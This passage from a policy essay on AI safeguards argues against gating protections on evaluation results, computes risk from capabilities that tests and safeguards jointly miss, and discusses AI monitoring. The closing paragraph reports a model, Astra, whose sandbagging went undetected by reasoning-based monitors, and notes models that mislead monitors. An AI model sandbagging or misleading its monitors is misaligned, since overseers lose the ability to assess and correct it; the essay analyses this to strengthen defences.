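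These calculations assume that the developer cares about everyone's losses. In practice, the developer pays for the safeguards and loses the customers they annoy, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a weapon or a cyberattack. A company that considered only its own finances would therefore keep too many safeguards gated on evaluation results. Gating also makes a worrying result expensive, as Astra's delay illustrates, and so gives the company a reason to test less rigorously. Safeguards that run regardless of the results would reduce that incentive.

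Making safeguards conditional on evaluation results seems defensible when the safeguards are expensive or intrusive and the model has low general ability. It is much harder to defend when the safeguards are cheap, or when the model is so capable that its developer would be only mildly surprised to learn that it was dangerous.

### Shared causes that remain

Using a safeguard regardless of evaluation results ensures that it runs, but it may still fail for the same reason as the evaluation. Suppose that nobody has anticipated one in a hundred dangerous capabilities, so the tests always miss it and no safeguard detects it. If the tests miss another 9 percent and the safeguards work as before in those cases, the chance of harm from one attempt is about 0.022 (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.125 + 0.01 × 1). Running all three strong layers on every model would lower this only to 0.011. Without the unanticipated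 capabilities, the same change lowered the risk from 0.0134 to 0.001.

Margins, precautionary rules and triggers based on compute or general ability don't address this problem, because they only determine which models get the existing safeguards. Separate lists of threats and outside evaluators can help if they really differ. So can safeguards that don't need to recognize the subject, such as secure weights, limits on network access and the ability to suspend a model quickly.

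More monitoring doesn't solve the problem of a model that can mislead its monitors. OpenAI's rule for models at Sol's level ensures that Astra's training and evaluations are monitored, but the monitors rely partly on the same written reasoning that failed to reveal Astra's sandbagging. OpenAI also expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. This would let its safeguards improve along with its models, but it would also expose more layers of protection to the errors that language models share. Fixed rules and hard limits on what a model can access would therefore become more valuable, even where an AI monitor catches more problems on average.
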